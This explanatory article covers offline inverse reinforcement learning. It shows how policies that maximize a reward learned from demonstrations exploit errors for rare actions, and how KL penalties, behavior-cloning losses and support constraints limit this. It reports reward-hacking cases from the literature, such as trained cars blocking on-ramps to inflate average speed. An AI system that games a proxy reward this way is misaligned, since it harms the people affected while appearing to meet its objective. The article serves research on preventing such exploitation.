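# Keeping an optimized policy close to the demonstrator when the reward is learned from demonstrations

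## What goes wrong when a policy maximizes a reward learned from demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make sequences of decisions that collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number for each decision. For many tasks, such as driving or nursing, nobody can supply that number because there is no agreed formula for doing the task well. But there is often a log of people doing it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from such a log a reward function that would explain the recorded choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then look for behavior that scores even higher on that reward than the recorded choices do.

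Demonstrations support the learned reward only near the demonstrated behavior, but the policy that maximizes that reward often behaves differently. Researchers have therefore developed methods that keep the policy close to the demonstrator, though the result may be little more than a copy of the demonstrator.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard vocabulary. A *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every nearby car. An *action* $a$ is what the driver does in it. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *reward function* $r(s,a)$ scores each step. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later steps counting for less:

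$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often the policy visits each state and action, with later steps discounted by the discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. Up to a constant factor, the return is the reward averaged over the occupancy measure. An error in the reward for an action therefore affects the return in proportion to how often the policy takes that action, and has no effect if the policy never takes it.

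The *demonstrator* is the person or policy whose behavior the log records. The log contains states and actions but no rewards, which is what makes the problem "inverse" (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). Learning is *offline* when it uses only this fixed log, with no new trials in the environment and no new feedback.

The simplest use of the log is *behavior cloning*, which trains a model by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It uses no reward, and a faithful clone repeats the demonstrator's mistakes about as often as the demonstrator made them. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward meant to capture the demonstrator's intent. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) notes that people can inspect a reward and reuse it when the environment changes. A policy that maximizes a reward can also make the demonstrator's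 best choices more often than the demonstrator did. These advantages depend on how well the *learned reward*, which the algorithm infers from the log, matches the *true reward*, which measures what the designers want and which the learner never sees.

### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

A reward of zero for everything fits the demonstrations because it makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Lazzati and colleagues note that a reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others also fits. That reward contains no information about the task beyond what is in the demonstrations.

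Less trivial alternatives exist too. Take any reward $r$ that fits, pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s, a]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 in one state and zero elsewhere. Every action in that state gains 10, and every action that leads there loses the discounted equivalent. (An action that stays there does both.) The long-run values of all actions within any one state therefore shift by the same amount, and the comparison between them does not change. Kang works this out for the softmax model behind much of modern inverse reinforcement learning, in which the demonstrator takes actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value. Under that model, with the transition probabilities and the discount factor known, earlier results in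 econometrics and machine learning show that this is the only ambiguity left.

That ambiguity is harmless on its own, because $r$ and $\tilde r$ lead to the same behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by comparing the ambiguity a data source leaves in the reward with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. They find that the ambiguity of most data sources is not a problem when the goal is only an optimal policy in the same environment. But the result assumes unlimited data, a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses, and an unchanged environment. If the transition probabilities change, and the reward may depend on the next state, the data can leave the reward essentially arbitrary wherever the change occurred.

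Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal demonstrator's trajectories leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the demonstrator never visited. The one exception is that the reward for leaving the visited region may have to be low enough to offset the value of the states beyond it, so that leaving is never the better choice.

Enforcing that condition requires knowing where the undemonstrated actions lead, and offline data generally don't show this. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the full set of rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal can't be learned from data that cover only part of the environment. More data of the same kind don't help, because the missing transitions never appear in them. An alternative is to keep only rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under every possible guess about the missing transitions. But if the data come only from a demonstrator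 who always takes the same action in a given state, any such reward must score that action at least as high as every alternative in each state the demonstrator visits. Lazzati and colleagues call this undesirable because it pushes inverse reinforcement learning back toward behavior cloning.

In practice, the learned reward is usually a neural network fitted to a finite log of demonstrations. The network assigns a reward to every action, including actions that don't appear in the log. The rewards for those actions depend mostly on how the network happens to extrapolate.

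### A four-action example

A single decision with four possible actions is enough to show the damage.

| Action | Demonstrator's probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.001 | −10 | 5 |

The demonstrator earns $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.099 \times 0 - 0.001 \times 10 = 1.19$ in true reward, and the same behavior scores 1.205 under the learned reward. The learned reward looks very accurate on any test that uses the demonstrator's own choices. It is exactly right for 99.9% of those choices, and its average absolute error is 0.015.

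A policy that maximizes the learned reward takes D every time, because D has the highest learned reward. It gets a learned reward of 5 but a true reward of −10. The error of 15 at D was there before optimization, but its weight rises from one in a thousand under the demonstrator to one under the new policy.

Checking the reward against held-out demonstrations would probably not catch this, because D is missing from a log of 100 choices about 90% of the time, and even from a log of 1,000 choices 37% of the time.

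These numbers are assumptions chosen to isolate one failure. A softmax model fitted to unlimited data from this demonstrator would assign each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a constant, which would rank A above B and put D last. The example instead assumes that the learned reward is correct for the three common actions, so only D causes errors. Legitimate improvement is also possible, since always taking B earns 2 and the demonstrator earns 1.19.

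An error like the one at D is dangerous because it makes the learned reward too high. If the learned reward for D had been −100, the policy would have correctly avoided D. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect rewards in general, describes the familiar harmful case, in which a bad output has a higher proxy reward than the truly best output, as D does here with 5 against B's 2. It also describes a subtler case. If the learned reward for D were 1.5, above the demonstrator's average but below B's reward, full maximization would still end at B, but a policy that improves by small gradient steps could stall around D on the way, which slows the gain in true reward.

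### Wrong rewards and wrong values

Because the example has only one decision, it can go wrong only if the learned reward is wrong at D. This is *reward error*. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) describes it as a standing problem in offline inverse reinforcement learning, where existing algorithms often overestimate the reward of actions outside the data. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls it "reward extrapolation error". The same thing happens with rewards learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes this to a difference in distribution. A reward model that predicts well on the original answers is not guaranteed to do so on the answers a policy produces after optimization, some of which may be of a kind entirely missing from the original data.

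Tasks with many steps add *value error*, which can occur even when the reward is perfectly correct. Most algorithms for such tasks estimate a function $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They can't read this off the log directly, so they build it up from their own estimates, repeatedly moving $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

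The maximum in the target is taken over every action available in the next state, including actions nobody demonstrated there. Suppose the best demonstrated action in that state is worth 2, but the network extrapolates a value of 5 for an undemonstrated one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the future part of the target is 4.5, whereas the best demonstrated action would give 1.8. Training on this target inflates the value of the action that led to that state, which the demonstrator may have taken often, and further updates carry the error back to earlier states.

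The highest reward estimate tends to be too high even when the errors average zero, because taking a maximum favors actions whose rewards are overestimated. If 100 actions are all worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one, the largest estimate will average about 2.5.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how severe value error can be. They trained DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, on fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used the simulator's hand-written reward, so there was no reward error. When trained on a million steps recorded from an expert, the agent soon drifted toward actions the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. In another test, two agents trained simultaneously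 with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one chose the actions that went into the data. The other did worse in every trial.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) finds the same tendency in successors to deep Q-learning, though it studies known rewards rather than learned ones. The average action in the datasets had about 60 to 80% of the largest possible magnitude, while the actions that maximized the learned values were almost always at the edge of the permitted range. Normalizing the network's layers, a common way to stabilize training, did not prevent this.

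Algorithms that also learn a model of the environment's dynamics and plan inside it can fail in a similar way. If the model wrongly predicts that an untried action leads to a good state, planning will favor that action.

Value error and reward error are hard to tell apart from the policy's behavior, because in both cases it takes an unfamiliar action whose score is too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists an offline policy with a badly extrapolating value estimate among its examples of reward hacking. New trials in the environment can correct value error, because the agent tries the overrated action and receives less reward than estimated. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such overestimates can even be useful online because they encourage exploration. But new trials don't correct reward error if the learned reward also scores them. In the four-action example, a policy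 could take D a million times and record a reward of 5 every time. Correcting this error requires new information about the true reward.

Policy constraints were first used to reduce errors in value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed restricting the policy to actions similar to those in the data, where the estimates are better supported. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) traces the field's growth from 2019, as researchers either pulled policies toward the recorded behavior or made value estimates deliberately conservative. For finite environments without randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that their constrained form of Q-learning matches or beats the recorded behavior from any state in the data. The theorem assumes that the recorded rewards are correct. If a learned reward replaces them, the theorem guarantees only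 that the policy does at least as well as the recorded behavior on the learned reward.

Researchers now use the same kind of constraint against reward error, most prominently when training chatbots on rewards learned from preferences. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explicitly distinguishes this problem from the one in offline reinforcement learning, which is poor coverage by the data. A policy that maximizes a reward learned from a fixed set of demonstrations faces both problems, because its value estimates are sums of learned rewards.

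### What counts as exploitation

To say whether a constraint works, one needs a line between a policy that is merely imperfect and one that has exploited its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues draw it at the performance of a *reference policy*, which they call the base policy. In the offline setting this is usually a clone of the demonstrator. Write $R$ for the true reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. A policy $\pi$ optimized for the learned reward exploits it when

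$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

If optimization yields less true reward than the reference policy did, the designers would have done better to keep that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues, who call this "reward hacking", also require the optimized reward to correlate positively with the true one over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Without this requirement, a program designed to minimize the true reward would count as reward hacking, even though it is working as intended. In the four-action example, the correlation under the demonstrator is about 0.74, so the learned reward qualifies as a reasonable stand-in, but maximizing it still has disastrous results.

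Their experiments show how far the true reward can fall. They trained policies with no constraint in five environments. Training was online, in simulators or on freshly generated text, so gaps in a fixed dataset did not affect the results. Four of the rewards were hand-written and the chatbot's came from human preferences, so none came from demonstrations. For the chatbot, a larger and more robust reward model stood in for the true reward.

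| Environment | Reward the policy maximized | True reward of reference policy | True reward after unconstrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Average vehicle speed | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic response | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | Small model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 |
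| Tomato-watering grid | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the traffic case, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive more or less normally. The trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely and average speed rose, but drivers stuck on the ramps faced endless commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so ordinary driving would not have revealed the flaw in the measure.

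The threshold for exploitation is set at the reference policy, so it depends on how good the demonstrator is. A demonstrator who always took action C would earn 0, and a policy that earned 0.5 would not count as exploiting its reward, even though it could have earned 2.

The definition also allows some bad behavior. A policy that chooses D with probability $p$ and B otherwise earns $2 - 12p$ in true reward and $2 + 3p$ in learned reward. Its true reward falls below the demonstrator's 1.19 once $p$ exceeds 0.0675, so a policy that takes D 6% of the time, sixty times as often as the demonstrator, still counts as acceptable. The learned reward keeps rising as $p$ passes this threshold, so a designer who can see only the learned reward cannot tell when the policy has crossed it.

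## How does a penalty keep a policy near the demonstrator?

A penalty method subtracts a charge from the learned reward when the policy departs from the reference policy. An action that the demonstrator rarely took must then score much higher than the usual ones before the policy will take it often. The most common charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision with learned reward $\hat r(a)$, the new policy is the one that maximizes

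$$F_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the reference policy's, averaged over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero when the policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the reference never takes. The penalty subtracts $\beta$ units of learned reward for each unit of divergence, where $\beta$ is the regularization strength.

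### Deriving the best policy

The maximum has an exact formula. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\hat r(a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta\log Z$$

Now put this expression for $\hat r(a)$ into $F_\beta$. The terms containing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

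$$F_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer.

As $\beta$ grows without limit, every exponential approaches 1 and the policy becomes the reference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest learned reward among those the reference ever takes. In between, the formula multiplies the odds of one action against another by the exponential of their reward difference divided by $\beta$. Two actions with equal learned rewards therefore keep the ratio they had under the reference, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. The policy also gives positive probability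 to exactly the same actions as the reference. A neural clone usually gives every action a little probability, so in practice the penalty makes bad actions rare without ruling them out.

The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so the optimal policy $\pi^*$ must get at least $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ more learned reward than the reference does. No similar bound holds for the true reward.

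The formula describes training that continues until it converges. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers of language models do not always include an explicit penalty. The models typically stay near the reference anyway, because training starts there and rarely converges.

### The four-action example with a KL penalty

In the four-action example, D is the rare, harmful action whose learned reward is 5 instead of −10. At $\beta = 2$ the formula multiplies the demonstrator's probabilities for A, B, C and D by $e^{0.5}$, $e^{1}$, $e^{0}$ and $e^{2.5}$, or about 1.65, 2.72, 1 and 12.2. The results are 0.989, 0.815, 0.099 and 0.012, and dividing each by their sum, 1.916, gives the new probabilities.

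| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Learned reward | True reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (demonstrator) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.349 | 0.077 | 0.002 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.426 | 0.052 | 0.006 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.541 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 1.66 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.381 | 0.002 | 0.513 | 3.43 | −4.26 | 3.10 |

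At $\beta = 2$ the policy improves on the demonstrator because it takes B more often and still rarely takes D. At $\beta = 1$ it takes B even more often, but it also takes D 3.6% of the time, and the true reward falls below the demonstrator's 1.19, so this is exploitation. At $\beta = 0.5$ it takes D more than half the time. The learned reward increases with each row down the table.

The highest true reward for any $\beta$ here is about 1.31, at $\beta$ near 1.75, while always taking B would earn 2. Lowering $\beta$ raises the probability of B relative to A, but it raises the probability of D relative to B even more, because the learned reward is three points higher for D than for B and only one point higher for B than for A.

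### A Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a belief update. They write about language models, whose rewards usually come from human preferences rather than demonstrations. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. They define an event, "this output is optimal", whose probability is the exponential of the reward. This requires negative rewards, but subtracting a large enough constant from all of them makes them negative without changing $\pi^*$. Bayes' rule then gives the formula for $\beta = 1$, and other values of $\beta$ rescale the reward.

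In the example, the prior odds of D against B are 1 to 300. At $\beta = 1$, the three-point difference in learned reward multiplies these odds by $e^3$, about 20, so the posterior odds are 1 to 15. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^6$, about 403, so D becomes more likely than B.

On this reading, the formula assumes that a point of learned reward is equally strong evidence for every action. In a log of 1,000 choices, about 300 demonstrations support the learned reward for B, while at most one supports the reward for D. A careful statistician would discount the evidence for D, but the KL penalty gives it full weight, so only D's low prior counts against it.

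Korbak and colleagues defend the penalty for a different reason. Without it, a language model learns to produce only the highest-scoring text. They want varied output, so they would object to this even if the reward were perfect. A designer who learns from demonstrations may not object, since always taking B would be ideal in the example. We therefore need separate evidence that the penalty protects against reward errors. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view helps little in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

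### Which way round the divergence goes

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty above, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the new policy's actions, and most authors call it *reverse* KL. *Forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's actions. (Some papers swap the names.)

Forward KL is convenient offline because, up to a constant, it equals the average of $-\log \pi(a)$ over the demonstrator's actions, and the logged data already contain a sample of those actions. This average is the ordinary behavior-cloning loss. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses forward KL for this reason.

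Reverse KL requires the reference policy's probability for each action the new policy proposes. The designer usually has to estimate this probability with a clone, whose estimates for rare actions are extrapolations. Suppose the clone in the example gave D a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001 and lowered C's probability by the same amount. At $\beta = 2$ the policy would then take D 6% of the time, and the true reward would fall from 1.30 to 0.70.

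Even so, reverse KL protects much better against an error like the one at D. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, give the best policy under a forward KL penalty:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{c - \hat r(a)}$$

where $c$ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta = 5$ this gives a true reward of 1.23 in the example, close to the 1.25 under reverse KL. At $\beta = 2$ it takes D 46% of the time and earns −3.91.

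Forward KL penalizes the policy only for giving too little probability to the demonstrator's actions. Taking D 46% of the time leaves less probability for A, B and C, which adds a penalty of 1.25 points of learned reward at $\beta = 2$. The policy gains 1.80 points by taking D this often, which is more than the penalty. Under reverse KL, the penalty for the same policy would be 5.0 points.

Even if the demonstrator had never taken D, the forward penalty would still allow it 46% of the time, while the reverse penalty would forbid it. Zhao and colleagues point out that forward KL stays finite when a policy takes actions missing from the data. The best policy may then be impossible to determine offline, unless the designer restricts the choice to demonstrated actions or assumes some link between the rewards of different actions. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies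 the training of language models, derives a related bound. Under forward KL, the probability of not taking the top-scoring option is at most $\beta$ divided by that option's lead over the runner-up. In the example, the policy must therefore choose D at least a third of the time at $\beta = 2$.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when the policy network cannot represent the ideal distribution. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three actions whose ideal probabilities are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. If the network can produce only the policies (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.05, 0.75), minimizing reverse KL selects the second, because the first takes an action 75% of the time that should be taken only 5% of the time. Minimizing forward KL selects the first, because the second gives only 5% probability to the action that should be most common.

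Suppose half the demonstrating drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Under forward KL, a policy limited to a single bell-shaped distribution of steering angles will cover both sides and often steer down the middle. Under reverse KL, it will settle on one side. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that uses this property to learn from logs that combine several demonstrators. The algorithm also strengthens the penalty in states where the recorded actions vary little. On simulated walking robots with hand-written rewards, it beat earlier methods on most datasets and did best on the mixed ones.

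*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two directions while training a small language model on mathematical reasoning. Reverse KL also worked better there, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task required. This result doesn't show that reverse KL protects against bad rewards.

Reverse KL also has a weakness, which is that the penalty can grow too large when the clone's action distribution is too narrow. If that distribution is Gaussian, a deviation of 0.1 from the average action adds 0.5 to the divergence when the standard deviation is 0.1, but 50 when it is 0.01. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this in online training with the environment's own reward, using a clone whose average actions reached 60% of optimal performance and varying only its standard deviation. As the standard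 deviation approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stalled or collapsed.

### Adding a cloning loss: TD3+BC

A simpler method needs no estimate of the demonstrator's probabilities. TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, trains a *critic*, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$, and an *actor*, which outputs one action $\pi(s)$ for each state. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a cloning loss to the actor's objective and called the result TD3+BC:

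$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\alpha}{\text{mean}\,|Q|}\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log. The first term moves the actor toward actions the critic rates highly, and the second pulls it toward the recorded action. A larger $\alpha$ weakens the constraint, which is the opposite of the effect of a larger $\beta$.

Dividing $Q$ by its average absolute value keeps the balance between the $Q$ term and the cloning term steady when the scale of the reward changes. If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared error in each dimension cannot exceed 4, but the size of $Q$ depends on the units of the reward. Without the division, multiplying every reward by ten would make the cloning term a tenth as important relative to $Q$.

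Dividing by the average absolute value doesn't cancel the other ambiguity in a learned reward, an equal shift in the values of all actions in a state. Suppose typical values are 1 and 2, and an equally good reward makes them 101 and 102. The average absolute value grows from 1.5 to 101.5, so after division the difference between the two actions is about 68 times smaller. The policy then stays much closer to the data, even though the ranking of the actions hasn't changed. With learned rewards, the same $\alpha$ may therefore keep the policy more or less close to the data depending on which reward the algorithm infers.

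Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC with hand-written rewards on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark of simulated robots. With $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout, its scores totaled 979, versus 975 for the best earlier method they ran and 595 for plain behavior cloning. Training took 39 minutes, versus more than two hours for that earlier method. Varying $\alpha$ between 2 and 3 made almost no difference, but performance on some tasks began to fall at 1 and at 4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline in 2026.

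In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out that the squared error is a KL penalty between bell-shaped policies with a fixed spread. With equal spreads, the two directions of KL are identical, and the penalty cannot explode as it does with an overconfident clone. But the squared error measures only the distance between two actions, not how often the demonstrator took either. Cai and colleagues show how this affects demonstrations that form two clusters. If half the drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 and half by steering to 1, the average squared error is smallest at 0, which steers into the obstacle.

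### Penalties over many steps

When a task has many steps, the value $Q(s,a)$ replaces the learned reward in the formula for the best policy, which then applies separately in each state. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the KL divergence between whole episodes is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) applies this to language models, where the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the text if the model deviates at a constant fraction of its steps.

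A small divergence per step can therefore add up to a large change over an episode. If the four-action decision comes up 100 times in an episode, the policy for $\beta = 2$ has a divergence of 0.05 per decision but 5 per episode. It takes D at least once in 47% of episodes, compared with 9.5% for the demonstrator.

A limit on the whole episode's divergence also allows a policy to deviate sharply in a single step, which a limit on each step would not. Taking D with certainty in one step adds $\log 1000$, about 6.9, to the divergence. Under an episode limit of 7, a policy could copy the demonstrator for 99 steps and then take D, but a limit of 0.05 on every step would prevent this.

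Korbak and colleagues treat a whole text as a single choice, so their formula multiplies the reference probability of the text by the exponential of its total reward divided by $\beta$. This works because the language model's own choices are the only source of randomness while it writes. In other settings, the environment is random too. For example, a driver cannot make other cars' lucky moves more likely. The designer then has to work out the best policy state by state, counting the penalties that each action will lead to later.

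Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared algorithms that count these later penalties with algorithms that do not. Their framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor-critic), can apply the penalty only when it updates the policy, or can also include it in the target for the value estimate:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\big[\,Q(s',a') - \beta\, D(\pi(\cdot|s'),\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s'))\,\big]$$

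where $D$ is any measure of divergence and $a'$ is the new policy's action in the next state.

Suppose the policy first chooses between two actions that the demonstrator takes equally often. The first leads to the four-action decision, and the second leads to a safe state where the policy earns a learned reward of 1.5 without deviating from the demonstrator. At $\beta = 1$, the policy earns a learned reward of 1.66 in the four-action decision, or 1.41 after subtracting the penalty. If the penalty applies only to the policy update, the first action has the higher value, since 1.66 exceeds 1.5. If the value target also includes the penalty, the second action has the higher value, since 1.5 exceeds 1.41. The second action is the right choice if the safe state's true reward is also 1.5, because the true reward in the four-action decision is only 1.12.

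Wu and colleagues trained policies on 20 datasets from four simulated robots, using hand-written rewards and data from partly trained policies with added noise. Including the penalty in the value target was slightly better in most cases but slightly more sensitive to settings. They also tried four versions of the divergence, including two ways of estimating reverse KL, and none was consistently best. They suggest that the noise in their data varied the states more than the actions within each state, and they expect the choice of divergence to matter more in single-decision problems, such as the four-action example.

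Tuning mattered more than either choice. Reusing the settings from another divergence for KL made KL wrongly appear worse. The settings were chosen by running policies in the real environment, which a designer working offline cannot do.

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov et al., 2023) updated TD3+BC and gave separate strengths to the penalty on the policy and the penalty in the value target. Removing the policy penalty cut the average score by 84%, from 72.2 to 11.4, while removing the value-target penalty cut it by only 1%. Removing the normalization layers from the critic halved the average score, so the policy penalty alone did not control value error. These tests again used hand-written rewards, and none included a mistaken reward, so they can't show whether penalizing the policy or the value target protects better against one.

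### A reference that moves

The penalty keeps the policy near the demonstrator only if the reference stays fixed. Hu and colleagues replace the reference with the latest policy after each round of training. Each update is small, but over many rounds the policy can move far from the demonstrator. For a single decision, $t$ rounds at strength $\beta$ give exactly the same policy as one round at $\beta/t$. In the four-action example, four rounds at $\beta = 2$ give the policy for $\beta = 0.5$, which has a true reward of −4.26.

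This freedom is useful when the rewards are correct. Hu and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, the method approaches the best policy that uses only demonstrated actions. With D4RL's hand-written rewards, it beat earlier methods on most tasks. But when they trained neural networks, using only a moving reference often made learning unstable, so they added back a penalty for departing from the original data.

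## How does limiting a policy to demonstrated actions differ?

A KL penalty applies to any change in how often each action is taken, even a shift between two actions that the demonstrator takes often. Suppose a demonstrator picks uniformly at random among ten actions, and one of them is far better than the rest. A policy that always takes the best action has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from the demonstrator. Its penalty is therefore about $2.3\beta$, even though the demonstrations contain plenty of data on that action.

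A *support constraint* has no such charge. It forbids every action that the demonstrator takes with probability below some floor $\epsilon$, and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest in any proportions. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, define the permitted policies as

$$\Pi_\epsilon = \{\pi : \pi(a\mid s) = 0 \ \text{whenever}\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s) < \epsilon\}$$

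They also bound how far a policy trained under such a constraint can fall short of the best possible one. One term in the bound grows when the permitted policies can reach states that are scarce in the data, and the other grows when the constraint excludes good policies. Raising $\epsilon$ shrinks the first term but may enlarge the second. The bound assumes the reward is correct, so it covers only value error.

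In the four-action example, a floor of 0.01 excludes D, which the demonstrator takes once in a thousand choices. The policy then always takes B and earns 2, the highest possible true reward. With the best KL penalty, it earned only 1.31. Any floor above 0.001 and up to 0.3 gives the same result as 0.01. A floor below 0.001 allows D, which the policy then always takes, earning −10. A floor between 0.3 and 0.6 also excludes B, so the policy always takes A and earns 1, less than the demonstrator's 1.19.

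The floor excludes D no matter how large the error in its learned reward. If the learned reward for D were 50 instead of 5, a policy with a floor of 0.01 would still take B, while a KL-penalized policy at $\beta = 2$ would take D almost every time.

But the floor depends entirely on accurate probabilities. Suppose again that a clone gives D a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Under the KL penalty at $\beta = 2$, this error reduced true reward by 0.60. Under a floor of 0.01, it reduces true reward by 12, because D is now permitted and the policy always chooses it. A floor also excludes rare skilled actions along with rare blunders. If D's true reward were 5, the policy would lose three points by excluding it. If the demonstrator acts nearly at random, a floor permits almost every action, so it protects against almost no errors in the learned reward.

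### Estimating what the demonstrator does

With only four actions, the designer can count how often each one appears in the log. The simplest rule permits any action that appears at all, but this rule gets worse with more data because a longer log is more likely to contain D. Requiring an action to make up at least 1% of the log works much better with 1,000 choices. D would then have to appear at least ten times, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. With 100 choices, a single appearance is still enough for D to be permitted.

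Counting fails when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because the demonstrator almost never repeats exactly the same angle and often visits each state only once. The designer must instead fit a model that uses data from similar states and nearby angles to give each angle a probability *density*, and set the floor on that density. A density has units, and 1 per radian is about 0.017 per degree. So a density floor of 0.01 doesn't mean "at least 1% of the time", and its strictness depends on how the designer measures the action.

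The shape of the fitted model also matters. When drivers avoid an obstacle at 0 by steering to either −1 or 1, a single bell curve fitted to their choices has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is 0.40 at the obstacle and 0.24 at −1 and 1. A density floor of 0.3 would therefore forbid both demonstrated maneuvers and permit the collision.

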